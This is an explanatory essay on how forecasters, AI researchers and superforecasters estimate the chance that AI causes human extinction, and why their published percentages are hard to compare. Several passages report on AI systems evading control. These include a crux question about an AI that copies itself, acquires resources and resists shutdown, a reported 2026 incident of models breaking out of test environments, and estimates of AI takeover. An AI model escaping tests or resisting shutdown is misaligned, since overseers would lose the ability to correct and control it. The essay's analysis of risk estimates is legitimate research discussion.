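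Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once and could keep improving itself until it found a way. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

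The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts gave a median 20% chance of catastrophe and 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all dangers, and the expert medians include every kind of expert. Despite their lower estimates, superforecasters, like the experts, gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent these disasters.

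Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk an embarrassing result, and they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern need not reflect bias, though, because someone who thinks AI becomes lethal only after it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100.

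### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

When a question will be answered early, organisers can reward accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. A common version squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and uses the result as a penalty. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance and forecasts 10% expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. Forecasting 0% or 20% would raise the expected penalty to 0.10.

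This scoring method doesn't work for extinction, because in every future where someone is left to do the scoring, extinction hasn't happened and a forecast of 0% scores best, whatever the forecaster believes. The formula also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities, even for disasters that leave survivors. Someone who believes the probability is 1% expects a penalty of 0.0100 for writing 0% and 0.0099 for writing 1%.

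*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes *reciprocal scoring*, which lets organisers score forecasts within days instead of decades. They split skilled forecasters at random into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who described a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. If all the forecasters study the question carefully and expect the other team to do the same, each forecaster's own estimate should be a good guide to the other team's median.

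That condition may not hold, because the two teams could agree in advance to write 5% and score perfectly without thinking about AI at all. They could also settle on the same well-known number without talking. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock discuss both dangers and want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. But the background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, thought that many people had treated the best-known figure, 10%, as the pessimist's position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

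In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Only the predictions about other people counted toward the score for these questions. A participant who put the probability of extinction at 20% could therefore earn full marks by correctly predicting that most superforecasters would write less than 1%.

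The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. This is a reason to favour low estimates if people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to predict the future well. Hadshar reports some evidence that they do for short-range questions, but none yet for long-range ones.

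She also describes a weakness in this evidence. Superforecasters did better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which makes their predictions more accurate if they hold the majority view. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. So part of the link between good scores and low estimates could arise even if the low estimates were wrong.

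Questions about other people's answers can confuse researchers too. The discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched a later panel, records an error that the institute then corrected. It had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, but first reported the answers as the probabilities that those descriptions would come true. Someone who is certain that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would put the probability that most panelists will choose it close to zero, not at 25%.

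### What the participants complained about

Several participants were unimpressed by the effort others made. One, whom the organisers had classed as a superforecaster, said he wasn't one, that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that a teammate thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One forecaster apparently estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future.

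A few absurd answers among 88 superforecasters can hardly change the median, but using the median doesn't protect against people who copy a respectable number or never revise their first one. Low effort may therefore explain the failure to converge better than it explains the size of the estimates. Participants had already been working for months when superforecasters and experts met in mixed teams, and some said their motivation had declined. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

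Participants also complained about the format and about one another. A superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most felt the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, when a few deserved nearly all of it. He found many of his colleagues took recent progress in AI for another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. A less worried participant thought most of the worried people knew machine learning only superficially. Others wanted to talk by video instead of in comment threads.

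Recruitment also matters, because the 3% is the median of specialists who were willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction, and other AI researchers might have given a different number. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the world's most urgent problems.

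### Eight weeks of arguing about AI alone

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and one subject. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 people who were very concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned participants.

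The median sceptic spent 80 hours participating and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that five-point drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

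These percentages describe a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe usually means. Apart from extinction, the study counted only a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment by AI systems would not count if the economy boomed and most people lived. The groups were just as far apart on a simpler question, the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

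Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average weighted by probability is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, which is 25% again. A consistent person's estimate already averages over what she expects to learn, so she can't predict which way a question will move it on average. A good crux can still bring two people's estimates closer if each would be surprised by a different answer.

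The best question they found was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if 2030 arrived without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

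In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. These incidents are the sort of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, but they did not show that an AI can sustain itself and resist shutdown. It would be useful to know whether any of the 11 have changed their estimates.

Economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

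The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad in that time, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. Many sceptics also found their own estimates for this century worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues saw a deeper difference in the two groups' starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that large mammals had often died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, a reader argued that long chains of reasoning about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably not good enough to be an exception.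 The objection is serious, but the organisers had chosen these forecasters because they disagreed, so failing to persuade them is weaker evidence against the argument than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters would be.

Another reader noticed that when the concerned group summarised its own case, its first point was that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this point out when they summarised the same case. The institute judged that each side could describe the other's arguments well. That may be true in general, but this was a large omission after eight weeks.

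### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The figures below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to the results that occurred.

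| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because they all stem from one surprise, the speed at which language models improved. Multiplying the ratios between the columns as if the results were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, while treating them as a single event gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Both figures concern how fast AI improves, not whether it kills anyone.

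The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated by a factor of 60 how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, while superforecasters overestimated it by a factor of 32. Specialists may simply expect rapid progress in whatever technology they follow, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

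Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individually, however, they did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

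The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, for AI or anything else. A second batch of questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

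### What the newer panels forecast

Since 2025 the institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that take the median respondent 44 minutes, which is long for a survey but far less than the 80 hours the sceptics spent.

Superforecasters on the panel have moved closer to the experts on how much AI will matter by 2040. Members rated this in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06.

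On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The median forecast in both groups is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Superforecasters also expect that by 2028 an AI will be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and experts expect this by 2030.

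Even these revised forecasts soon looked low. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could reliably handle tasks of about an hour and a half. Experts and superforecasters expected this to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe directly. It used the same threshold as the 2022 tournament, the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, and did not ask about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030:

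| Assumed progress | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI specialists surveyed in 2022 gave an estimate of 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The newer panel has different members from a wider range of professions, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show that experts have become less worried. There is stronger evidence that the same people give an estimate five times as high when they imagine faster progress. Any single expert figure for this century therefore depends partly on a guess about how fast AI will progress in the next few years.

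The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So a general belief among good forecasters that AI is harmless can't explain why superforecasters gave such a low estimate for extinction in 2022.

### Whether the records favour low numbers or discredit them

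The superforecasters' record of accuracy is weak support for their 0.38% estimate. They earned that record mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within a year or two, and in the tournament they were no more accurate than the experts. Such a record also can't show whether the risk is closer to 0.38% or to the specialists' 3%. That would require observing many comparable threats. With a hundred unrelated threats, the chance that at least one would strike is 95% if each carries a 3% risk, compared with 32% if each carries a 0.38% risk. Nobody has a hundred such threats to observe, and surviving until 2030 won't settle the question, since even the specialists gave extinction by then only a 0.02% chance.

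Superforecasters' estimate deserves real weight. They have done well on political questions, and AI specialists have no special knowledge of how governments would fight back. Superforecasters were also less likely to belong to a movement that already feared AI. These reasons don't justify treating the estimate as a measurement, however.

Other readers dismiss the superforecasters for getting AI progress so wrong. A survey after the tournament helps show how much that mistake matters. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. AI specialists gave 2% without that assumption and 6% with it, so the superforecasters' figure was still a sixth of the specialists' when both groups assumed AGI.

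Those two answers are consistent with a belief that AGI had about a 22% chance of arriving by 2070. The panel's 2026 forecasts seem compatible with raising that chance to 60%. If the superforecasters did so and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction would nearly triple, from 0.225% to about 0.6%, but would still be small.

A critic can reply that the 1% came from the same failure of imagination, since people who pictured AI as slightly better software may have kept that picture when told to assume AGI. That is plausible, and it justifies some loss of trust in the whole estimate. But readers who reject the superforecasters' estimate entirely still have the 3% from the tournament's AI specialists. The concerned group's 20% came from people the organisers had chosen for their concern, and the forecasting errors of 2022 are not evidence for that figure.

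### Prediction platforms and why a market can't pay

Prediction platforms, unlike tournaments, let people revise their forecasts for years. On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts on public questions, users put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9% when Hadshar compared forecasts in 2023. They put the chance of an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity at about 4%. Both figures fall between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and those of its specialists. The 1.9% figure dates from soon after GPT-4's release, so it may not match users' current forecast.

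*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that cash prizes for the top few places in Metaculus tournaments encouraged forecasters to hide information from rivals and to exaggerate. Suppose twenty contestants all believe an event is 70% likely, and there is one prize for the best score. If they all write 70%, they tie, and each can expect a twentieth of the prize. If one of them writes 99% instead, that contestant wins the whole prize if the event happens, which is a 70% chance by their own estimate. The paper also found that the scoring rule on another platform, Good Judgment Open, wasn't proper.

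A Metaculus user who wants to maximize points on an extinction question should enter the lowest probability the site allows, because no one would be left to score the forecast if extinction happened. The Metaculus figure was well above that minimum, which suggests that many users gave sincere estimates rather than trying to maximize their points.

Betting real money makes the problem worse. Suppose an exchange sells one share that pays $1 in 2100 if humans have died out and another that pays $1 if they haven't. The extinction share is worthless because nobody would be alive to collect. The survival share pays in every future where its owner or heirs can spend the money, so it is worth as much as a guaranteed dollar in 74 years, however likely extinction is. At 2% annual interest above inflation, that dollar is worth about 23 cents now.

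On exchanges like this, the two prices normally add up to $1. The extinction share could therefore trade at any price up to 77 cents without anyone being able to profit by correcting it, because betting against extinction would mean paying more than 23 cents for the survival share. If the exchange paid interest on traders' money, they would buy survival shares until those cost nearly a dollar, and the extinction price would fall to almost nothing. In both cases, the extinction price would not depend on how likely anyone thought extinction was.

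Caplan's solution, paying the pessimist in advance, works between two people who trust each other to pay what they owe. Among strangers on an exchange, the price would also depend on who seemed likely to repay. Markets can work for disasters that leave winners alive to collect, such as an AI accident that kills 50 people. Traders would still have to judge how often an accident of that size leads to human extinction, and no exchange can pay them for judging that correctly.

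## Why two estimates are rarely about the same thing

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that his colleague Samuel Marks then posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets broaden the event to include outcomes about as bad as extinction. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the death of every human might give 15% or 50% to this broader event, but a reader who saw both posts could easily take them for the same claim.

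Arithmetic can remove some of these differences, but only with the help of assumptions that the forecasters themselves never made.

### Extinction and disempowerment

Few people have given separate numbers for extinction and for the wider set of disasters. One who did was a reader of the 2023 project in which sceptics and worried forecasters argued about AI for eight weeks. This reader mostly shared the worried group's estimates, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI as a whole. At that ratio, a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome means a 5% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of an outcome that humanity survives.

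Another pair of numbers appears in the discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which reports the February 2026 poll of Summit attendees. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover has around a 25% chance of leading to literal extinction. Multiplying the two gives just under 9%. A journalist could accurately report Shlegeris's estimate as a 35% risk of AI takeover or as a 9% risk of extinction from one.

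Greenblatt also expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive, on average. If a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, they account for 25 of those 50 percentage points, so the other three quarters must kill about a third of humanity on average. A takeover that doesn't count as extinction would therefore still kill well over two billion people on average.

For the 9%, the takeover must happen within ten years, but Greenblatt counts any extinction it causes within 300 years. The estimate leaves out futures in which informed people freely choose to die out or to become something very different.

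Sometimes two estimates concern different outcomes and the forecasters also disagree. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which covers the 2022 tournament, asked how to reconcile two estimates for 2100. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters, had given a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, assuming no catastrophe occurred before the relevant kind of AI was developed. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

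If half of all takeovers were that deadly, Samotsvety's figure would fall to 12.5%, still about six times the superforecasters'. The choice of outcome would explain the whole gap only if about one takeover in twelve killed so many people so quickly. That share seems too low for anyone who expects takeovers to be violent, though it might be plausible to someone who expects AI to gain control by making itself indispensable. A reply to the reader's question similarly said that the two forecasts are hard to compare directly but too far apart for the groups to agree.

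### Ten years or a century

If the risk is the same every year, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction in ten years sees roughly twenty times as much risk in that decade as one who gives 5% in a century. When only the percentages are reported, the first forecaster looks just twice as worried. The chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the yearly risk, so 5% in a century corresponds to about 0.5% in ten years. A 10% chance in ten years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1.05%, or a 65% chance of extinction over a century.

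Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said that he sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". The summary in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives no time frame. His estimate matches Hubinger's if he meant the next ten years, but if he meant a century with a steady risk, his figure for the next ten years would be about 1%.

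The assumption of a steady risk is convenient, but probably wrong for AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a more general formula, in which the chance of surviving until time *t* is

*M*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *m*(*s*) d*s*).

Here *m*(*s*) is the *hazard*, the risk of extinction per unit of time at each moment, and the integral adds it up over the whole period. The chance of survival depends only on this total. A total of about 0.105 gives a 10% chance of extinction, whether the hazard is spread evenly over ten years or concentrated in a single month. Converting a ten-year estimate into a hundred-year estimate therefore requires an assumption about how the hazard changes over time.

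According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and said the danger lay in future systems that might improve themselves. His 10% is therefore not spread evenly over the ten years.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the only danger comes from the arrival of superintelligence, which would have a 25% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise be permanently safe. She thinks it has a 40% chance of arriving in the next ten years, a 40% chance of arriving later in the century and a 20% chance of not arriving. Her estimate of the risk is therefore 10% for the decade (0.4 × 25%) and 20% for the century (0.8 × 25%). Someone who knew only her estimate for the decade and assumed the same risk every decade would calculate a 65% risk for the century.

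The tournament's AI specialists seem to have been closer to her view than to the steady-risk formula. At a constant risk, their 3% for extinction by 2100 would mean about 0.3% by 2030, but they gave 0.02%. In the tournament's closing survey, which asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. A constant risk from 2070 that reached 6% by 2100 would reach about 24% by 2200, so the specialists placed most of the risk in the first few decades after AGI.

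The superforecasters' medians on the same two questions were 1% and 3%. At a constant risk, 1% by the first date would imply about 4% by the second, so they apparently expected the danger to last. Only 23 specialists answered, and people's opinions can differ widely around a median. But if the pattern is real, the gap between the groups is sixfold for one date and little more than twofold for the other.

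A careless citation can change both the outcome and the time horizon of an estimate. Growiec and Prettner write that the philosopher Toby Ord put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six. Ord's estimate, from a 2020 book, was for existential catastrophe, which includes futures that people survive, and it covered a century, until about 2120. If the risk is steady over that century, one in six becomes about 14% by 2100. Applying the five-to-one ratio between very bad outcomes and extinction then gives less than 3% for extinction alone.

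### Estimates that assume something

A conditional estimate becomes an unconditional one through the *law of total probability*. Write *A* for the arrival of advanced AI by some date and *E* for extinction. Then

P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*E* given not *A*).

The superforecasters who answered the closing survey gave median estimates of 13% for AGI by 2070, 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, and 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 regardless of when AGI arrives. Multiplying the first two gives a 0.13% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and extinction follows by 2100. The remaining 0.095% has to come from the 87% of cases in which AGI doesn't arrive by 2070, so the risk in those cases is about 0.11%. That risk would include AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100 and AI that kills everyone without being AGI.

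The calculation is only approximate because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other, as one person's answers would be. The question that assumed AGI also covered extinction from any cause, not only from AI. In the tournament itself, the superforecasters had given 1% for extinction from all causes without assuming AGI. Some of the conditional 1% must therefore come from risks such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the calculation probably overstates how much AGI worried them.

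"Advanced AI" can also refer to different conditions. The closing survey also asked about *transformative AI*, which it defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above any earlier year's. Superforecasters gave that a 3.75% chance by 2070, less than a third of the chance they gave AGI, which the survey defined mainly by whether cheap AI can fully replace human labour. The specialists' estimate of extinction by 2100 was 6% assuming AGI and 3% assuming transformative AI. They may have taken an economic boom as evidence that people were still in charge. Readers need the definition of the condition to interpret a conditional estimate.

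Two people can also reach the same total from very different beliefs. Growiec and Prettner break doom into four steps: the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (*p*₃) and, if they don't at first, that nobody can correct it when they later go wrong (*p*₄). Their formula is

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

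Someone who answers 50% at every step gets 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will come, but gives 30%, 30% and 50% to the other steps, also gets about 19%, so the two appear to agree. If a lab then builds such AI, the first person's estimate doubles to 37.5% and the second person's stays the same.

The Harvard audience of March 2026 had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". A respondent who chose the middle range may have a much lower unconditional estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that governments will intervene effectively, and that intervention would cut the risk from 50% to 10%. Her overall estimate is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%, so the assumption nearly doubles her answer even though her beliefs are the same.

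The possibility of intervention is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the audience's median of about 50% and the 5% that AI researchers gave to almost the same question in 2023. Even if intervention removed the danger completely, the audience would have to consider it 90% likely for their estimate to fall from 50% to 5%. Kestin and Soares add that the surveys had different audiences and answer formats, and were separated by more than two years of AI progress. Familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the people who had heard most about AI risk began the evening with estimates similar to everyone else's.

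### Percentages, odds and round numbers

The largest known effect of an answer format comes from a survey that the organisers of the 2022 tournament ran alongside it. When asked for percentages, 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In the follow-up survey that Grace discusses, people from the same sample read ten reference probabilities before filling in the blank in "1 in X". Besides the risk of being killed by lightning, the list included 1 in 2 for tails on a coin and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%, the typical answer in percentages. A 2% risk would justify an enormous effort to prevent it, but the typical respondent using the "1 in X" format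 thought AI less likely to end humanity this century than a random newborn was to become president.

The organisers had changed both the number format and the examples at once. Percentages may draw people to numbers between 1 and 99, since most everyday percentages, such as a candidate's chances, lie in that range, whereas "1 in X" odds are familiar from lotteries. But the examples also act as an anchor, and several of them were tiny risks. An online commenter suggested separating the two effects by showing one group the tiny risks as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group the odds of ordinary events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If only the first group's estimates fell sharply, the examples would be responsible.

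The experiment didn't include experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. A hundredfold shift, thousands of times weaker than the one in the public survey, would reduce the specialists' 3% estimate to 0.03%.

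Milder changes in a question's format do affect AI researchers' answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain years, and asked others in which year the probability would reach certain levels. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Any estimate of human extinction by 2100 depends on when advanced AI arrives, so the format of the question about timing can affect that estimate too.

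Rounding is a smaller but widespread problem. The economist Charles Manski, who has studied surveys that ask for probabilities, writes that people commonly use single percentage points near 0 and 100 and multiples of five in between, and that they answer "50%" more often than nearby values. The answers from AI researchers look similar. On the general version of Grace's extinction question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points around a median of 5%, which would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%. On the version about losing control, the span was 29 points, which would fit quartiles of 1% and 30%.

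Anyone whose real estimate lies between about 3% and 7% may round it to 5%. The median belief could almost double, from 3.5% to 6.5%, without changing the published median. This is one reason not to read much into the researchers' median being 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Rounding can distort very small estimates even more. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.2% and rounds up to 1% reports five times their real estimate.

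An answer of 50% can mean either that someone judges two outcomes equally likely or that they have no idea. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who write 50% in surveys mean the second. Researchers call the resulting cluster of 50% answers the *fifty-fifty blip*. Mandel and Irwin (2023) presented probabilities to 1,202 people in words, in numbers or in both, and found the blip weaker but still present when numbers were included.

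The blip at 50% affects a mean much more than a median. Suppose one in ten of the researchers who answered Grace's general question wrote 50% to mean that they had no idea. Their answers would contribute five points to the mean of 16.2%, which would fall to about 12.4% without them. The median would probably still be 5%, because it would move only to the 45th percentile of the original answers.

Splitting a question into steps can change the estimate given by someone who knows nothing about the answer. Asked a single question about doom, such a person might answer 50%. Growiec and Prettner ask four questions instead, and someone who answers 50% to each, whom they call "radically agnostic", ends up with an estimate of 19%. Adding more steps that must all go wrong would lower the figure further. The difference comes from the design of the questionnaire and is not evidence about AI.

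Verbal labels can also push answers upwards. In the Harvard poll, the range that included 4% was labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who put the risk at 4% may have thought a one-in-25 chance was too high for that label and chosen the next range up.

### Four estimates on common terms

Newspapers might print four of the best-known figures side by side: Hubinger's 10%, the Summit's 25%, the AI researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. A fair comparison requires them all to refer to the same event. The simplest is human extinction caused by AI by 2100, given whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take. The superforecasters' figure already refers to this event, except that it also counts a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Applying the other three figures to it requires the following assumptions.

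- **Hubinger.** His outcome fits, but his horizon is ten years. If all the danger lies in one transition during those years, the figure for 2100 is the same 10%. If the yearly risk stays constant, it is about 54%. He said "above 10%", so both are minimums.
- **The Summit.** Its date fits, but its 25% covers extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause. Dividing by five to isolate extinction leaves 5%. AI's share of that is unknown. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026 and attributed about three of the five points to AI. With the same share, the Summit's figure becomes 3%, and with AI responsible for everything it stays at 5%.
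- **The AI researchers.** The version of the question with a deadline covers 100 years from 2023, and extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A constant risk reduces 5% to 3.8% by 2100, while a risk that comes early leaves it at 5%. Dividing by five gives 0.8% to 1%.

| Source | As published | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | At least 10%, or at least 54% with a constant risk |
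| Summit attendees, median | 25% | 3% to 5% |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 0.8% to 1% |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.38% |

The Summit's published figure was two and a half times Hubinger's. After conversion it is at most half of his, because most of the Summit's 25% was for outcomes that he didn't include. The highest published figure was 66 times the lowest. After conversion, the highest is at least 26 times the lowest, and more than 140 times if Hubinger's yearly risk is assumed to be constant.

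When the estimates are adjusted to cover the same outcome, the gap between AI researchers and superforecasters shrinks from thirteenfold to between twofold and threefold. Much of their apparent disagreement about the danger may therefore come from estimating different outcomes. The fivefold gap between the researchers and the Summit participants barely changes, because their questions were worded similarly. That disagreement is probably real, and the most likely explanation is the organisers' choice of whom to ask.

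All of this depends on the five-to-one ratio, which is one reader's guess applied to thousands of other people. If half of the researchers' 5% was for literal extinction, their converted figure is 1.9% to 2.5%, or five to seven times the superforecasters' estimate. If only a twentieth of it was for extinction, the figure is about 0.2%, which is lower than the superforecasters' estimate. Nobody asked the researchers how they divided the 5%, so the published data can't even show which group thinks extinction is more likely.

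The timing of the estimates makes the comparison more doubtful. *Assessing near-term accuracy* found that the superforecasters, who answered in 2022, underestimated AI progress. If a 60% chance of AGI by 2070 nearly tripled their 0.38% estimate, the result would be about 1.1%, slightly above the researchers' converted figure, though the researchers might have raised theirs too.

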